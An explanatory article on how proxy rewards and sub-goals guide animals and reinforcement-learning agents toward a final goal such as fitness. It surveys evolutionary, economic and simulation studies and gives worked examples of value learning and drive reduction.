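# Proxy rewards and sub-goals: how organisms and learning agents are guided toward a final goal, and how the guidance fails

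## What are a final goal, a proxy reward and a sub-goal?

In psychology and computer science, a reward is a signal that makes an animal or a machine more likely to repeat what it has just done. These signals rarely measure the final goal. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, but animals sense sweetness, hunger, warmth and pain, not their future descendants. An engineer may want a clean office but give the cleaning robot one point for each can it picks up.

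An *agent* is anything that perceives and acts. Its *final goal* is the result that ultimately determines whether selection favours it or its designer judges it a success. A *proxy reward* is a reward for something that usually goes with the final goal but is not the same thing. A *sub-goal* is an intermediate result that an agent pursues because it helps to reach a later one. Biologists, psychologists and AI researchers all use versions of these three ideas, mostly under different names.

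### Three levels in one animal

A young monkey foraging for figs can illustrate a final goal, a proxy reward and a sub-goal. The final goal is fitness, an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, which selection favours over many generations. Nothing in the monkey's body measures fitness, but its body does register the sweetness of a ripe fig and the easing of hunger, and the monkey likes both without training. These *primary rewards* serve as proxies for fitness. According to Singh, Lewis and colleagues in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, primary rewards in animals work through processes that evolution hard-wired because of their relevance to reproductive success. Sub-goals are things the monkey learns to seek during its lifetime, such as the path to a stream and the fruit tree beyond it, though neither is sweet or eases hunger itself.

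Experiments can separate built-in rewards from acquired ones. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all behaviour is driven by bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or by things the animal has learned to associate with relieving them. A neutral sound that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself, but it stops being rewarding if food no longer follows it.

Exploration, unlike the sound, is a primary reward, as sweetness is. Singh and colleagues review findings that hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. The appeal of exploring persists without further pairing with food, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to learn to like it.

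Food preferences also depend on more than need. Animals eagerly eat food that corrects no bodily deficit, and temperature and texture affect how much they eat. Evolution made certain sensations rewarding, and those sensations usually came with nourishment.

Singh and colleagues turn this into a definition with two separate functions. A fitness function F takes the entire history h of an agent's life and returns one number. A reward function r takes features of the history so far and returns a number at each moment. The agent learns from r alone and never sees F. The best reward function is then the one whose learners end up fittest, on average, across the environments they might meet:

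r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

Here h is the life of an agent that learned from r. The formula does not require r to resemble F. The paper concludes that rewarded behaviours lie on a continuum, from those that bear directly on evolutionary success to those that bear on it only remotely. Eating is presumably near the direct end, and looking out of windows is well toward the remote end.

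### In what sense evolution has a goal

Evolution selects by a standard but has no intentions. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue that an explanation by purpose requires an agent that can have purposes, while an explanation by variation and selection does not. One of their examples is gravel on a road, which tends to end up at the edges. The stones have no bias toward the edges, but passing tyres keep knocking them out of other places until they land where tyres no longer hit them. A crystal grows in a similar way. Molecules drift at random in the solution, and those that happen to arrive in the right position and orientation stick.

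Organisms also reproduce, so the sorting in one generation sets the starting point for the next, and the results can become extremely intricate. This process involves no more foresight than the sorting on the road. For an animal, "final goal" is therefore shorthand for the standard that determined the sorting. For a robot, the phrase is literal, because a person wanted something and can object to the robot's behaviour.

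In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) argue that adaptation is not simply the maximising of fitness. Organisms only have to be viable enough to replicate, not as fit as possible. Genetic drift randomly changes how common a gene is in a population, whether or not the gene is advantageous. Species also escape competition by moving into new niches, and there is no common scale for ranking species as different as grass and grasshoppers.

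This is persuasive as a description of life as a whole, but less so for a single population, where two inherited variants compete and one leaves more copies. Hamidi and Deacon still distinguish two levels of goals. Their "terminal" goal is surviving long enough to replicate, which in the usual account operates across generations, and their "instrumental" goals, such as finding food or holding a steady temperature, operate within a lifetime.

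### Vicarious selectors

A monkey cannot learn from its own death. Bickhard and Campbell make the point for any system that maintains itself: the system either persists or ceases, and if it has ceased there is nothing left to receive the feedback. Learning within a lifetime has to run on a surrogate. (Other reasons for using proxies exist, many of them practical.)

The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who co-wrote that paper, called such a surrogate a *vicarious selector*, meaning one that selects on behalf of another. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the example of an animal that bites into a berry, tastes bitterness and spits it out. Poisonous fruit killed some of the animals that swallowed it, and animals that found such fruit bitter survived more often. Their descendants can now test a fruit with a single bite, which eliminates an action instead of an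 animal. The preface to a memorial issue for Campbell in the journal *Evolution and Cognition* (1997) quotes the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd on ordinary learning from reward and punishment: "the rules of learning select behaviors on behalf of natural selection."

A blind man's cane shows how a substitute test saves trouble. Cziko (1995), in *Without Miracles*, imagines a blind man trying to leave an unfamiliar house. If he feels along the walls by hand, he may trip over the furniture or fall down the stairs. A long cane doesn't tell him where the door is, so he still has to search, but when he guesses wrong, he can find out by tapping with the cane instead of tripping or falling.

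Campbell arranged such substitutes in a nested hierarchy, with genetic adaptation at the bottom and science at the top. Each level spares the organism some of the more harmful trials at the levels below. An existing substitute can also help produce another. In Heylighen's example, pain serves as a substitute for injury by making an animal pull back from a thorn. An animal that can anticipate the pain avoids the thorn bush on sight, so the look of the bush becomes a substitute for pain.

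The gut bacterium *E. coli* has only the lower part of this arrangement. As Cziko describes it, the bacterium can swim roughly straight or tumble. It keeps swimming while it senses that it is nearing food. Otherwise it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It doesn't remember the direction it just abandoned, so it may go that way again. *E. coli* therefore has a built-in test of better and worse but does not learn.

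Vicarious selectors make mistakes. For example, a preference for sweetness can lead an animal to eat poisonous fruit. Heylighen argues that natural selection weeds out organisms that make such errors systematically. This is true, but it takes generations, and selection can only act on errors that ancestors had the chance to make.

Campbell applied the idea much more broadly, claiming that vision and creative thought also work by blind trial and selection. Cziko, a sympathetic reader, concedes that Campbell did no psychological research to support the claim about thinking and admitted it would be very hard to test. The more modest claim about tastes and pains does not depend on these broader ones.

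### How a learner uses reward

*Reinforcement learning* is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from reward by trial and error. It precisely defines the two lower levels, the built-in reward and the things an animal learns to seek.

At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is its situation as far as it can tell. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward signal* (a single number), and arrives in a new state. High numbers correspond loosely to pleasure and low ones to pain. In an animal, this number would come from inside the body. Singh and colleagues distinguish a reward in the everyday sense, such as a fig, from the signal the brain produces in response, which also depends on how full the animal is.

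The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity it tries to make large is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a fig worth 1 counts as 1 when it comes at the next step, 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 one step after that. An agent with γ at 0 would care only about the very next reward.

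The *learned value* of a state, written V, is the agent's estimate of the G that will follow from it. The agent receives rewards directly, but it has to learn values from experience, and it needs them to choose well. Suppose the monkey stands at a stream. It can eat a sour berry, which gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the outing, or it can cross a fallen log that leads to the fig tree. Crossing the log gives no reward, but the fig is worth 0.81 from where the monkey stands, so it should cross.

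To learn this, the agent compares what it expected with what it found one step later. The difference is the *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The first two terms are the reward just received and the discounted value of the new state. The last term is the old estimate. If δ is positive, the outcome was better than expected, and the agent raises V(now) by a fraction α of the error. If δ is negative, it lowers V(now) in the same way.

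Let α be 0.5 and γ 0.9, and let every value start at 0. On its first trip, the monkey happens to wander from stream to log to tree, and eats. The first two moves produce no error, because the monkey expected no reward and received none. At the tree, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the tree rises to 0.5. On the second trip, stepping from the log to the tree still brings no reward, but now δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so the value of the log rises to 0.225.

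| Learned value after | Stream | Log | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 trips | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 trips | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| very many trips | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The log never yields a reward itself, but its learned value rises to 0.9. This is the difference between primary reward and learned value, and it explains why Hull's acquired rewards fade. If the monkey finds the tree bare on its fourth trip, the error there is 0 + 0 − 0.875, and the value of the tree drops by half. If the tree stays bare, its value sinks toward zero, and the values of the log and the stream before it fall too. But the sweetness of a fig from another tree still yields a reward of 1.

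The table also shows one answer to the *credit assignment problem*, which is how to find the earlier action that deserves credit for a later result. Before it ate, the monkey turned left at the stream, scratched its ear, crossed the log and ignored a bird. A method that uses only the outcome gives all these actions equal credit, so it needs a great many outings to average out the irrelevant ones. Natural selection has roughly the same problem, because each life produces only one count of descendants, and every inherited trait gets credit for it.

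Prediction errors let the agent judge each step by the state it leads to. Crossing the log gets credit because the tree already has value, while scratching gets none because it leaves the monkey where it was. Learning is slow, though, because in this simplest version credit moves back only one step per trip. On a path of a hundred steps, the first step gets no credit until the hundredth trip. This delay tempts designers to add rewards along the way.

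### A different quantity or a step on the way

A proxy reward and a sub-goal are easy to confuse because both stand between an agent and its final goal. A proxy reward is a different quantity from the final goal. If a monkey's final goal is to leave descendants, sweetness is a proxy because it is a property of fruit that went along with usable energy in the places where monkeys evolved. A sub-goal is an earlier event on a path that leads to the goal; for example, the monkey has to reach the tree before it can eat there. Only an observer who knows the final goal can call a reward a proxy. The monkey learns to eat figs for their sweetness, not as a means to having descendants.

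For a monkey, food is both a sub-goal and a proxy reward. Eating is a step toward leaving descendants, because a monkey that starves leaves none. It is also rewarding whether or not any offspring follow. Food doesn't always serve both roles equally well. If the monkey eats something sweet without nourishment, it gets the reward but comes no closer to breeding. A bland but nourishing root helps it breed, though eating the root gives very little reward.

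The cleaning robot's final goal is the clean office that the engineer wants, and its proxy reward is the point it earns per can. It also has to visit a charger when its battery runs down, but charging earns no points. The charger is therefore only a sub-goal, and the robot learns whatever value it attaches to it, as with the log. If the engineer started giving a point for every docking, the robot would have a reason to dock even with a full battery. That point would be a sub-goal reward, which is a reward for reaching an intermediate result whether or not the overall goal follows. Formal methods exist for dividing a task into parts that each have a sub-goal reward.

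## Why reward stand-ins rather than the final goal itself?

A stand-in can always diverge from the final goal, a risk that rewarding the goal directly might avoid. A monkey rewarded this way would take pleasure only in having offspring, and would eat figs only because it had worked out that eating leads to offspring. Economists have asked why real animals aren't like this, using the term *utility* for whatever a person or animal tries to increase when it chooses. According to most explanations, an animal doesn't know enough, and can't find out enough in one lifetime, to reason from the final goal back to what it should do next.

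### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal that cared only about offspring would have to judge its habits by the offspring they produced, but it has very few, since a couple in a stable population leaves two on average. Robson (2001) argued in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that such an animal is bound to make mistakes because its own experience is too small a sample.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) illustrates this with an individual choosing between two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. Option B has the reverse odds. A is better because it averages 5/3 offspring and B averages 4/3, but the individual doesn't know this. It tries each option once, commits to whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they gave the same number.

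| A yields | B yields | Probability | Individual commits to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4/9 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2/9 | A or B, by coin toss |
| 1 | 1 | 2/9 | A or B, by coin toss |
| 1 | 2 | 1/9 | B |

An individual that experiments and then commits has a 1/3 chance of committing to B (1/9 plus half of 4/9). One born with a liking for A never makes this mistake. Its preference reflects a huge sample, since its ancestors who liked A outbred those who liked B. It averages 1.67 offspring, while the experimenters average 1.56. At these rates, those born liking A double their numbers relative to the experimenters in about ten generations.

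Longer experiments don't help much. After three trials of each option, the individual still has a 21% chance of choosing B, and by then it has had nine offspring on average.

Meals are much easier to learn from than offspring, because an animal eats thousands of them. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models this as a *bandit problem*, in which an individual chooses repeatedly between gambles whose odds it doesn't know. The gambles yield food, and the individual has inherited a utility function that scores each amount of food by how many offspring it can be expected to produce. With this function, the individual can learn which gamble is best by following a simple rule of thumb, whatever the odds, and needs no beliefs about probabilities. Any rule that works for all possible odds must also choose as if it used this function.

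Robson compares such a utility function to the scoring system of Deep Blue, the chess computer. Deep Blue couldn't search to the end of a game, so it looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached, partly by the pieces left on the board. The score for a queen might come from a statistical analysis of many complete games, much as the sweetness of a fig reflects the results of many complete lives.

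Robson and Robalino use the economics of delegation to explain why evolution fixed the monkey's tastes but left it some choice in its behaviour. The owner of a firm sets a manager's incentives but leaves daily decisions to the manager, who knows more about them. Evolution is like the owner, and the individual is like the manager. The benefits of a balanced diet are stable enough for selection to act on, but the location of this week's figs is not. Fixed instructions would also take up a lot of room. By Robson's count, an animal that meets 100 foods in pairs would need 4,950 separate instructions about which to take, but it could make the same choices with 100 scores and the ability to compare them.

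Individuals who inherit a liking for A choose correctly only as long as A stays better than B. If the odds swap, they will never find the better option, while experimenters will still find it two times out of three. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects more broadly that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that human behaviour looks somewhat different once those ideas are considered. This objection doesn't affect the arithmetic of small samples, but how closely human tastes resemble the model's simple utility function is open to dispute.

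### Pleasure as a correction for poor judgement

Small samples explain why food should be pleasant, but not how pleasant it should be. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) works out how pleasant an act should be, given how well the animal judges its consequences.

Suppose a monkey sees fruit in a tree where a leopard may be hiding. It can climb up and eat, or stay on the ground and go hungry. Success means living long enough to reproduce. The chance of success is p if the monkey eats and q if it doesn't, so the true gain from eating is Δ = p − q. The monkey has only clues, such as a rustle in the leaves or its own thinness, from which it forms an estimate of the gain, δ. If success is worth 1 to the monkey, and the act of eating gives a pleasure y, it eats when

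y + δ > 0

If y is 0.2, for example, the monkey will eat even when it believes that eating lowers its chance of success, as long as it expects the drop to be less than 0.2.

Over generations, selection favours whichever y leads to the most successes. A slight change in y affects only the close calls, where δ is about −y and the monkey could go either way. If eating really helps on average in those cases, monkeys with slightly more pleasure in eating will do better. If it harms, monkeys with slightly less will. The best y is therefore the one at which the true gain in the close calls averages zero:

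E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

When y is 0, the close calls are the ones where δ is 0. So an animal should get no pleasure from eating only if eating and not eating really are equally good, on average, in the cases where it thinks they are. An animal that always draws the right conclusion from the clues it has will meet this condition, even if it doesn't know everything. A poor judge of evidence could meet it by luck, if its errors cancelled out in exactly those cases.

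One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples shows how unlikely this luck is. In it, p is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the monkey judges it perfectly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the monkey's impression of q is pure noise, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When the monkey is undecided, eating would actually raise its chance of success by 1/6 on average. More generally, the true gain averages 1/6 + δ/2. This is zero when δ is −1/3, so the best pleasure is 1/3.

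Under the same assumptions, the monkey succeeds 50% of the time with no pleasure in eating and about 52.5% of the time with a pleasure of 1/3. A monkey with perfect judgement would eat whenever p exceeded 1/3 and would succeed 55.6% of the time without any pleasure. The right amount of pleasure therefore closes a little under half of the gap caused by poor judgement. This monkey's errors cancel on average only when q is 1/2, and then the best amount of pleasure is zero. But animals face many situations with different values of q.

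The best amount of pleasure to attach to an act depends on the animal's error in close calls, because those are the only decisions that a small push can change. It matches neither the act's average usefulness nor the animal's average error. Suppose the true gain from eating is 0.1 + 0.5δ, where δ is the monkey's estimate of that gain. A monkey that typically estimates the gain at 0.8 is overrating food, since the true gain is then 0.5. But when its estimate is −0.2, the true gain is zero, so it underrates food in the close calls. The best pleasure is therefore 0.2, even though this pushes the monkey further toward eating.

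If the monkey's estimate were nearly worthless, so that the true gain was 0.1 + 0.05δ, the best level of pleasure would rise to 2. That is more than success is worth, so the monkey would eat regardless of what it believed. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking works like this. People can put it off for a few seconds before the urge becomes too strong to resist, and they rarely have good evidence that not blinking would be wise.

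An animal doesn't need to enjoy an act for its own sake if it already understands the consequences. If it enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it can value courtship for that reason, as the monkey at the stream came to value the log.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that better judgement is far harder to evolve than pleasure in useful things. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the more successful ones, however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. Innate knowledge of vitamin A and how its effects on the body influence reproduction would require a brain of a very particular design, which random mutation would have to find among vastly more possibilities. An individual also cannot learn the connection between nutrients and healthy births by trial and error in time to use it. Their model assumes that an animal processes all its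 evidence by a single rule. They admit that this is unrealistically strict, but their argument holds as long as judgement is coarse compared with the variety of situations.

This account also explains a familiar inner conflict. A hunter may have good evidence about the dangers of today's hunt but poor evidence about next year's food supply, since a run of good years doesn't rule out a famine. The hunter does best by trusting their own judgement about whether to hunt, but finding a steak within reach very hard to refuse. A moderate pleasure in eating steak, combined with discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten, can produce both results, while a single fixed pleasure in steak can't. People feel this discomfort when they put cashews back in the pantry to avoid spoiling their dinner.

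### What evolution "knows"

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the animal misreads its evidence. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) consider an animal that reasons correctly from what it knows but lacks some of the facts, and they find that it too needs more than a desire for offspring.

In their model, evolution "knows" something, s, that the individual doesn't. The word is a metaphor for features of the world that lasted long enough for selection to act on them, such as the value of fatty food. The individual knows something else, t, such as where its prey is and how strong it looks. Rayo and Robson prove that a utility function of the following form leads the individual to the action that is best in the light of both s and t:

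U = offspring + α(x, s)

Here x is the individual's action, and α is an extra attraction or aversion that depends on the action and on information accumulated through evolution. The individual never learns s but finds some actions more appealing than its own knowledge would justify. The proof's main assumption is that a higher state of the world always makes more of each action worthwhile.

In their simplest example, there is some ideal level for x, such as an amount of fat to eat, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. The utility function then becomes

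U = offspring − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

where λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1, measures how precise evolution's information is relative to the individual's. Suppose ancestral experience points to 10 units of fat, the individual's own evidence points to 6, and the ancestral information is three times as precise. Then λ is 0.75, the weight on the second term is 3, and the individual eats 9 units, three quarters of the way from 6 to 10. If the individual's own evidence were perfect, the weight would be zero and the individual would care only about offspring. As ancestral information becomes more precise, the weight grows without limit.

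Rayo and Robson illustrate the weighting with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater total danger because there are so many to cross. Ancestral experience provides precise information about large animals with fangs, and a hiker rarely has a good reason to approach one. Rivers are often worth crossing, and a hiker's own judgment at the bank is a better guide than any inherited fear. Rayo and Robson call the example an anecdote, but it shows why the strongest feelings need not be about the greatest dangers.

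The formula includes offspring, but Rayo and Robson point out that its division into two terms isn't unique. Offspring depend on the action and the state of the world, so the whole function could be rewritten without mentioning them. It can therefore apply even to an animal that has no idea of offspring. They also show that offspring alone would almost never be enough.

An individual with such a utility function would give up some expected offspring for more food. This trade didn't harm its ancestors, because their liking for food carried information that their expectations left out. The trade can do harm when that information is out of date. Rayo and Robson's example is the fall in human fertility as incomes rose.

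### Searching for the best reward

The economists derived their results with pen and paper, while Singh and colleagues used computers to search for the best reward function, which they define as the one whose learners end up fittest. Each search included the *fitness-based reward*, which the agent receives exactly when its fitness rises. The best reward function therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one, and the experiments measured how much better it could do.

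In the first experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half open for one step, and the agent had to eat during that step or the food was lost. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Every meal added one to fitness. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location.

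In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so agents could not gain fitness during that time. The best reward function beat the best fitness-based one in both versions. It gave the highest reward for eating, but it also gave hungry agents a higher reward when a box was half open than in other hungry states. In the longer version, this difference was small (−0.01 instead of −0.05), but it was enough to make the agents play with the boxes. By the time food appeared, they had already learned how to find and open the boxes.

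These agents also ran back and forth between the two boxes, eating from each. The trip took fewer than ten steps on average, while an open box took about ten to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box. But a reward for play could also be too strong. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

The second experiment produced a much larger difference. The world was a grid of nine squares forming three dead-end corridors, with one worm at the end of one of them. The agent couldn't see the worm until it reached the same square. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The reward had two parts:

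reward = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. An action that it has only just taken earns nothing from the second part, and one that it hasn't taken for 20 steps earns 0.95β₂. The researchers searched for the best weights β₁ and β₂, and averaged the results over 200 environments and 10,000 steps in each.

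| Reward | Weight on eating (β₁) | Weight on neglected actions (β₂) | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating alone | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random, because of how it planned. It counted how often each outcome had followed each action in each state, treated these frequencies as the true probabilities, and always took the action it expected to lead to the most reward. It assumed that any action it had never tried would leave it where it was. Until it found a worm, it expected no reward from any action, so it moved at random.

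Once the agent had eaten at the end of a corridor, it had recorded that going there sometimes led to food. But no worm could appear there again until the agent had eaten somewhere else. Each wasted return lowered the estimated odds of food but never to zero, so the agent kept going back, because it expected no food from the other corridors. Singh and colleagues describe its model as "hallucinating" food. The best agent used the same faulty model, but its reward for trying neglected actions grew the longer it stayed away from the other corridors, until it went to check them.

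The figure of 1.1 probably makes a reward for eating look worse than it is. Most learning programs take an occasional random action, but this one did so only to break ties, and a few more random moves would have freed it. The comparison with the random agent is more informative: the agent given the best reward gathered nearly seven times as much food. Even so, an agent that could remember which corridor it had just emptied would have needed the extra reward much less. Singh and colleagues conclude much the same, that rewards of this kind largely make up for an agent's limitations. A shaping reward could not have made up for them here, because it leaves the best behaviour for the original reward unchanged.

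The standard textbook on reinforcement learning, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises designers to use reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how. Barto also co-wrote Singh's paper, which still calls this good advice for designers who would otherwise guess. The successful rewards in the paper's experiments came from an extensive search.

Language models now carry out some of this search. In *RF-Agent* (2026), a language model adds or removes a component of an existing reward function, adjusts its weights, or combines useful parts of several functions. The system trains an agent on each new version and gives the language model the results. In *Habitats* (2026), a language model plans whole generations of reward functions. It receives the survivors, their scores and measures of quality and diversity, then decides which to alter and whether to create some from scratch. Both systems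 borrow mutation from biology, but the language model makes informed guesses about what to change.

### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

Singh and colleagues scored each life and picked the winners themselves. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, left out the scoring. Their agents live together in a flat, walled world, where they gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and simply by staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Newborns inherit their parent's reward function with small random changes, but not what the parent has learned. The reward at each moment is

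r = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × force of movement

The weights w₁ and w₂ can range from −10 to 10, and both start close to zero.

After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, nearly all agents in all five runs had a positive reward for food, usually with a weight above 4. This liking for food had evolved through births and deaths alone. The reward for movement varied more between runs. In three it settled slightly below zero, which saves energy much as fatigue does, and in the other two it became strongly positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that pleasure in moving helps newborns, which need a reason to explore before their first meal, even though it wastes energy in adults that already know how to find food.

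Selection was even less exact about other rewards. When the researchers added poisonous food that drained energy, agents in most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, though a smaller one than for normal food, and still survived. In a smaller world with plentiful food, rewards hardly evolved, probably because almost any agent could feed itself. These results qualify the economists' models, which assume that selection finds the best pleasure for every act. In these experiments, selection reliably produced a liking for the most important food, while less important rewards drifted. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) adds predators to a similar world, where agents inherit reward weights for what they sense as well as for what they eat and do.

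In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested whether a population could abandon a reward that had become harmful. The simulated creatures, called Ents, received a reward of 1 for each offspring, 0.3 for food and 0.3 for each coin they picked up. Coins were useless, and collecting them took time and energy. The Ents coped when up to 30 coins appeared every ten seconds, but at 50 or more, every population died out because the Ents spent too much time on coins and too little on eating and breeding.

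Bailey then gradually increased the supply of coins well past this level. All 80 populations with fixed rewards collapsed. Some could evolve bodily traits such as size and lifespan, but collapsed anyway. Others kept learning throughout their lives and lasted about 50% longer, but learning only made them better at collecting reward, and coins still gave reward. The populations collapsed even though their largest positive reward was for offspring. Rewarding something close to the final goal evidently isn't enough when the agent also gets plentiful reward for something useless.

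In other populations, the rewards themselves could change. When an Ent gave birth, the program compared the reward the mother had collected from each source with an inherited expectation for its age. The offspring inherited a slightly higher coin reward if the mother had gained more than expected from coins, and a slightly lower one if it had gained less. Ents that neglected coins tended to leave more offspring, so low coin rewards spread. The average fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04, the Ents left many coins on the ground, and 18 of 22 populations survived. When Bailey turned the coins into "vitamins" that gave energy and made reproduction more likely, the reward for them rose to the maximum of 1.

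The adjustment could also come too late. None of 12 populations survived a rapidly growing supply of strong poison. The fast increase in coins killed all 12 populations in which bodily traits evolved alongside rewards. Bailey suggests that random bodily changes did more harm than good under such stress.

Bailey's mechanism isn't pure natural selection, because a mother's experience directly altered what its offspring inherited. Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is closer to biology in this respect, and its agents kept their taste for poison in most runs. The two worlds differ too much to compare directly, but selection by birth and death alone may correct a bad reward more slowly than Bailey's results suggest.

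### When the final goal alone would do better

The case for rewarding stand-ins applies only to an agent that lacks information about its world. Samuelson and Swinkels find that an agent that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world does strictly better if it cares only about the number of its descendants. Similarly, in Rayo and Robson's model, an individual with all the information available to evolution needs no source of utility other than offspring.

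In the monkey and leopard example, a pleasure that once helped the monkey does harm after the monkey learns more. Suppose it finds out that its chance of success without eating is exactly 1/3. If it no longer gets pleasure from eating, it eats only when p is above 1/3 and succeeds 55.6% of the time. If it keeps its earlier pleasure of 1/3, it climbs the tree every time, however clear the signs of a leopard, and its success rate drops to 50%, below the 52.5% it had with the same pleasure and worse information.

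Few agents could meet the condition, though, because they would have to weigh all their evidence correctly from the start of life, not just learn to do so eventually. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent with enough time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method would arrive at the best behaviour with a simple fitness-based reward. But fitness depends on the whole of a life, including the part spent learning, and most lives are too short for the learning to finish. Computing power matters as well as knowledge. A chess program that could follow every line of play to its end would need a score for winning but not for pieces. Deep Blue had the complete rules of chess but couldn't search that far, so it had to count pieces too.

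Some gains in knowledge don't reduce the need for pleasure. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, the best amount of pleasure depends on the errors an animal makes when the choice is close. An animal that gets better at judging obviously good and bad meals, but not doubtful ones, would do best to keep its tastes as they are.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes experiments that use the final goal itself as the reward. In one version, an agent would receive a reward of 1 for every related set of genes still alive, scaled by how similar those genes are to its own. In another, it would gain reward for each birth and lose reward for each death, scaled the same way. The agent could find its own strategy for keeping its genes in existence.

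Such a reward arrives more often than one based on the number of the agent's own offspring, which eases the problem of small samples. It helps less with credit assignment, because a relative's survival depends on many actions, most of them by other agents. Bailey makes a similar objection to rewarding simulated animals only for surviving offspring. An animal has to find food, grow and meet a mate before it can earn that reward even once, and it is unlikely to do all this by chance.

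## How can a feeling report on the needs of a whole body?

A monkey needs water, salt, sugar and warmth, but the learning rule in the stream example used a single reward number, so some process has to turn many bodily conditions into that number. One detailed theory holds that an event is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to the condition it needs.

### From essential variables to drives

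The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, used the term *essential variables* for quantities that must stay within limits for an organism to survive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes similar "viability variables" for machines, such as available energy and heat load. An agent would lose reward when these left their preferred range, so that success at a task could not make up for a failing body.

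An animal can't use survival limits to judge which of two safe conditions is better. Clark Hull's theory of *drive reduction* provides a graded measure. A need is a departure from the body's best state, the need produces a drive to act, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it couldn't easily explain some facts. For example, food injected into a vein reduces hunger without being rewarding, and animals often act before they have any deficit.

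Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's idea into mathematics and combined it with reinforcement learning. (*Homeostasis* is the body's regulation of its own internal conditions.)

### Drive as a distance

The *internal state* H is a list of the body's regulated quantities, and the *set point* H* lists their ideal values. The drive D(H) is the distance between the two. The reward for an event is the amount by which the drive falls:

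r = D(H before) − D(H after)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of glucose and 4 units short of water. With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, its drive is

D = √(3² + 4²) = 5

A meal that removes the glucose deficit lowers the drive from 5 to 4, so its reward is 1. If the animal were not thirsty, the same meal would lower the drive from 3 to 0, and its reward would be 3. If the thirsty animal drank first, the reward would be 2 for drinking and then 3 for the meal. Thirst therefore makes food less rewarding, and a single number can still guide the animal to its more urgent need. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases of such competition: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

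Euclidean distance gets something else wrong. If the animal isn't thirsty, each unit of glucose earns 1, whether the animal is starving or nearly full. The general formula has two adjustable exponents:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Setting n = m = 2 gives Euclidean distance, but Keramati and Gutkin need n > m > 1 to match animal behaviour. With n = 4 and m = 2, a glucose deficit of 3 produces a drive of 9, and the three units of glucose that remove it bring rewards of 5, 3 and 1. Food is now worth more to a hungrier animal. The animal also avoids risk, because one certain unit brings a reward of 5, while a coin toss between two units and nothing brings 4 on average. Thirst still reduces the value of the whole meal, from 9 to about 2.4 if the water deficit is 4.

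These results depend heavily on the exponents. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is a plain sum of squares, and the meal earns a reward of 9 no matter how thirsty the animal is. The idea of drive alone therefore doesn't imply that needs compete. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution set the exponents, which is plausible, but modellers can still choose them to fit the behaviour.

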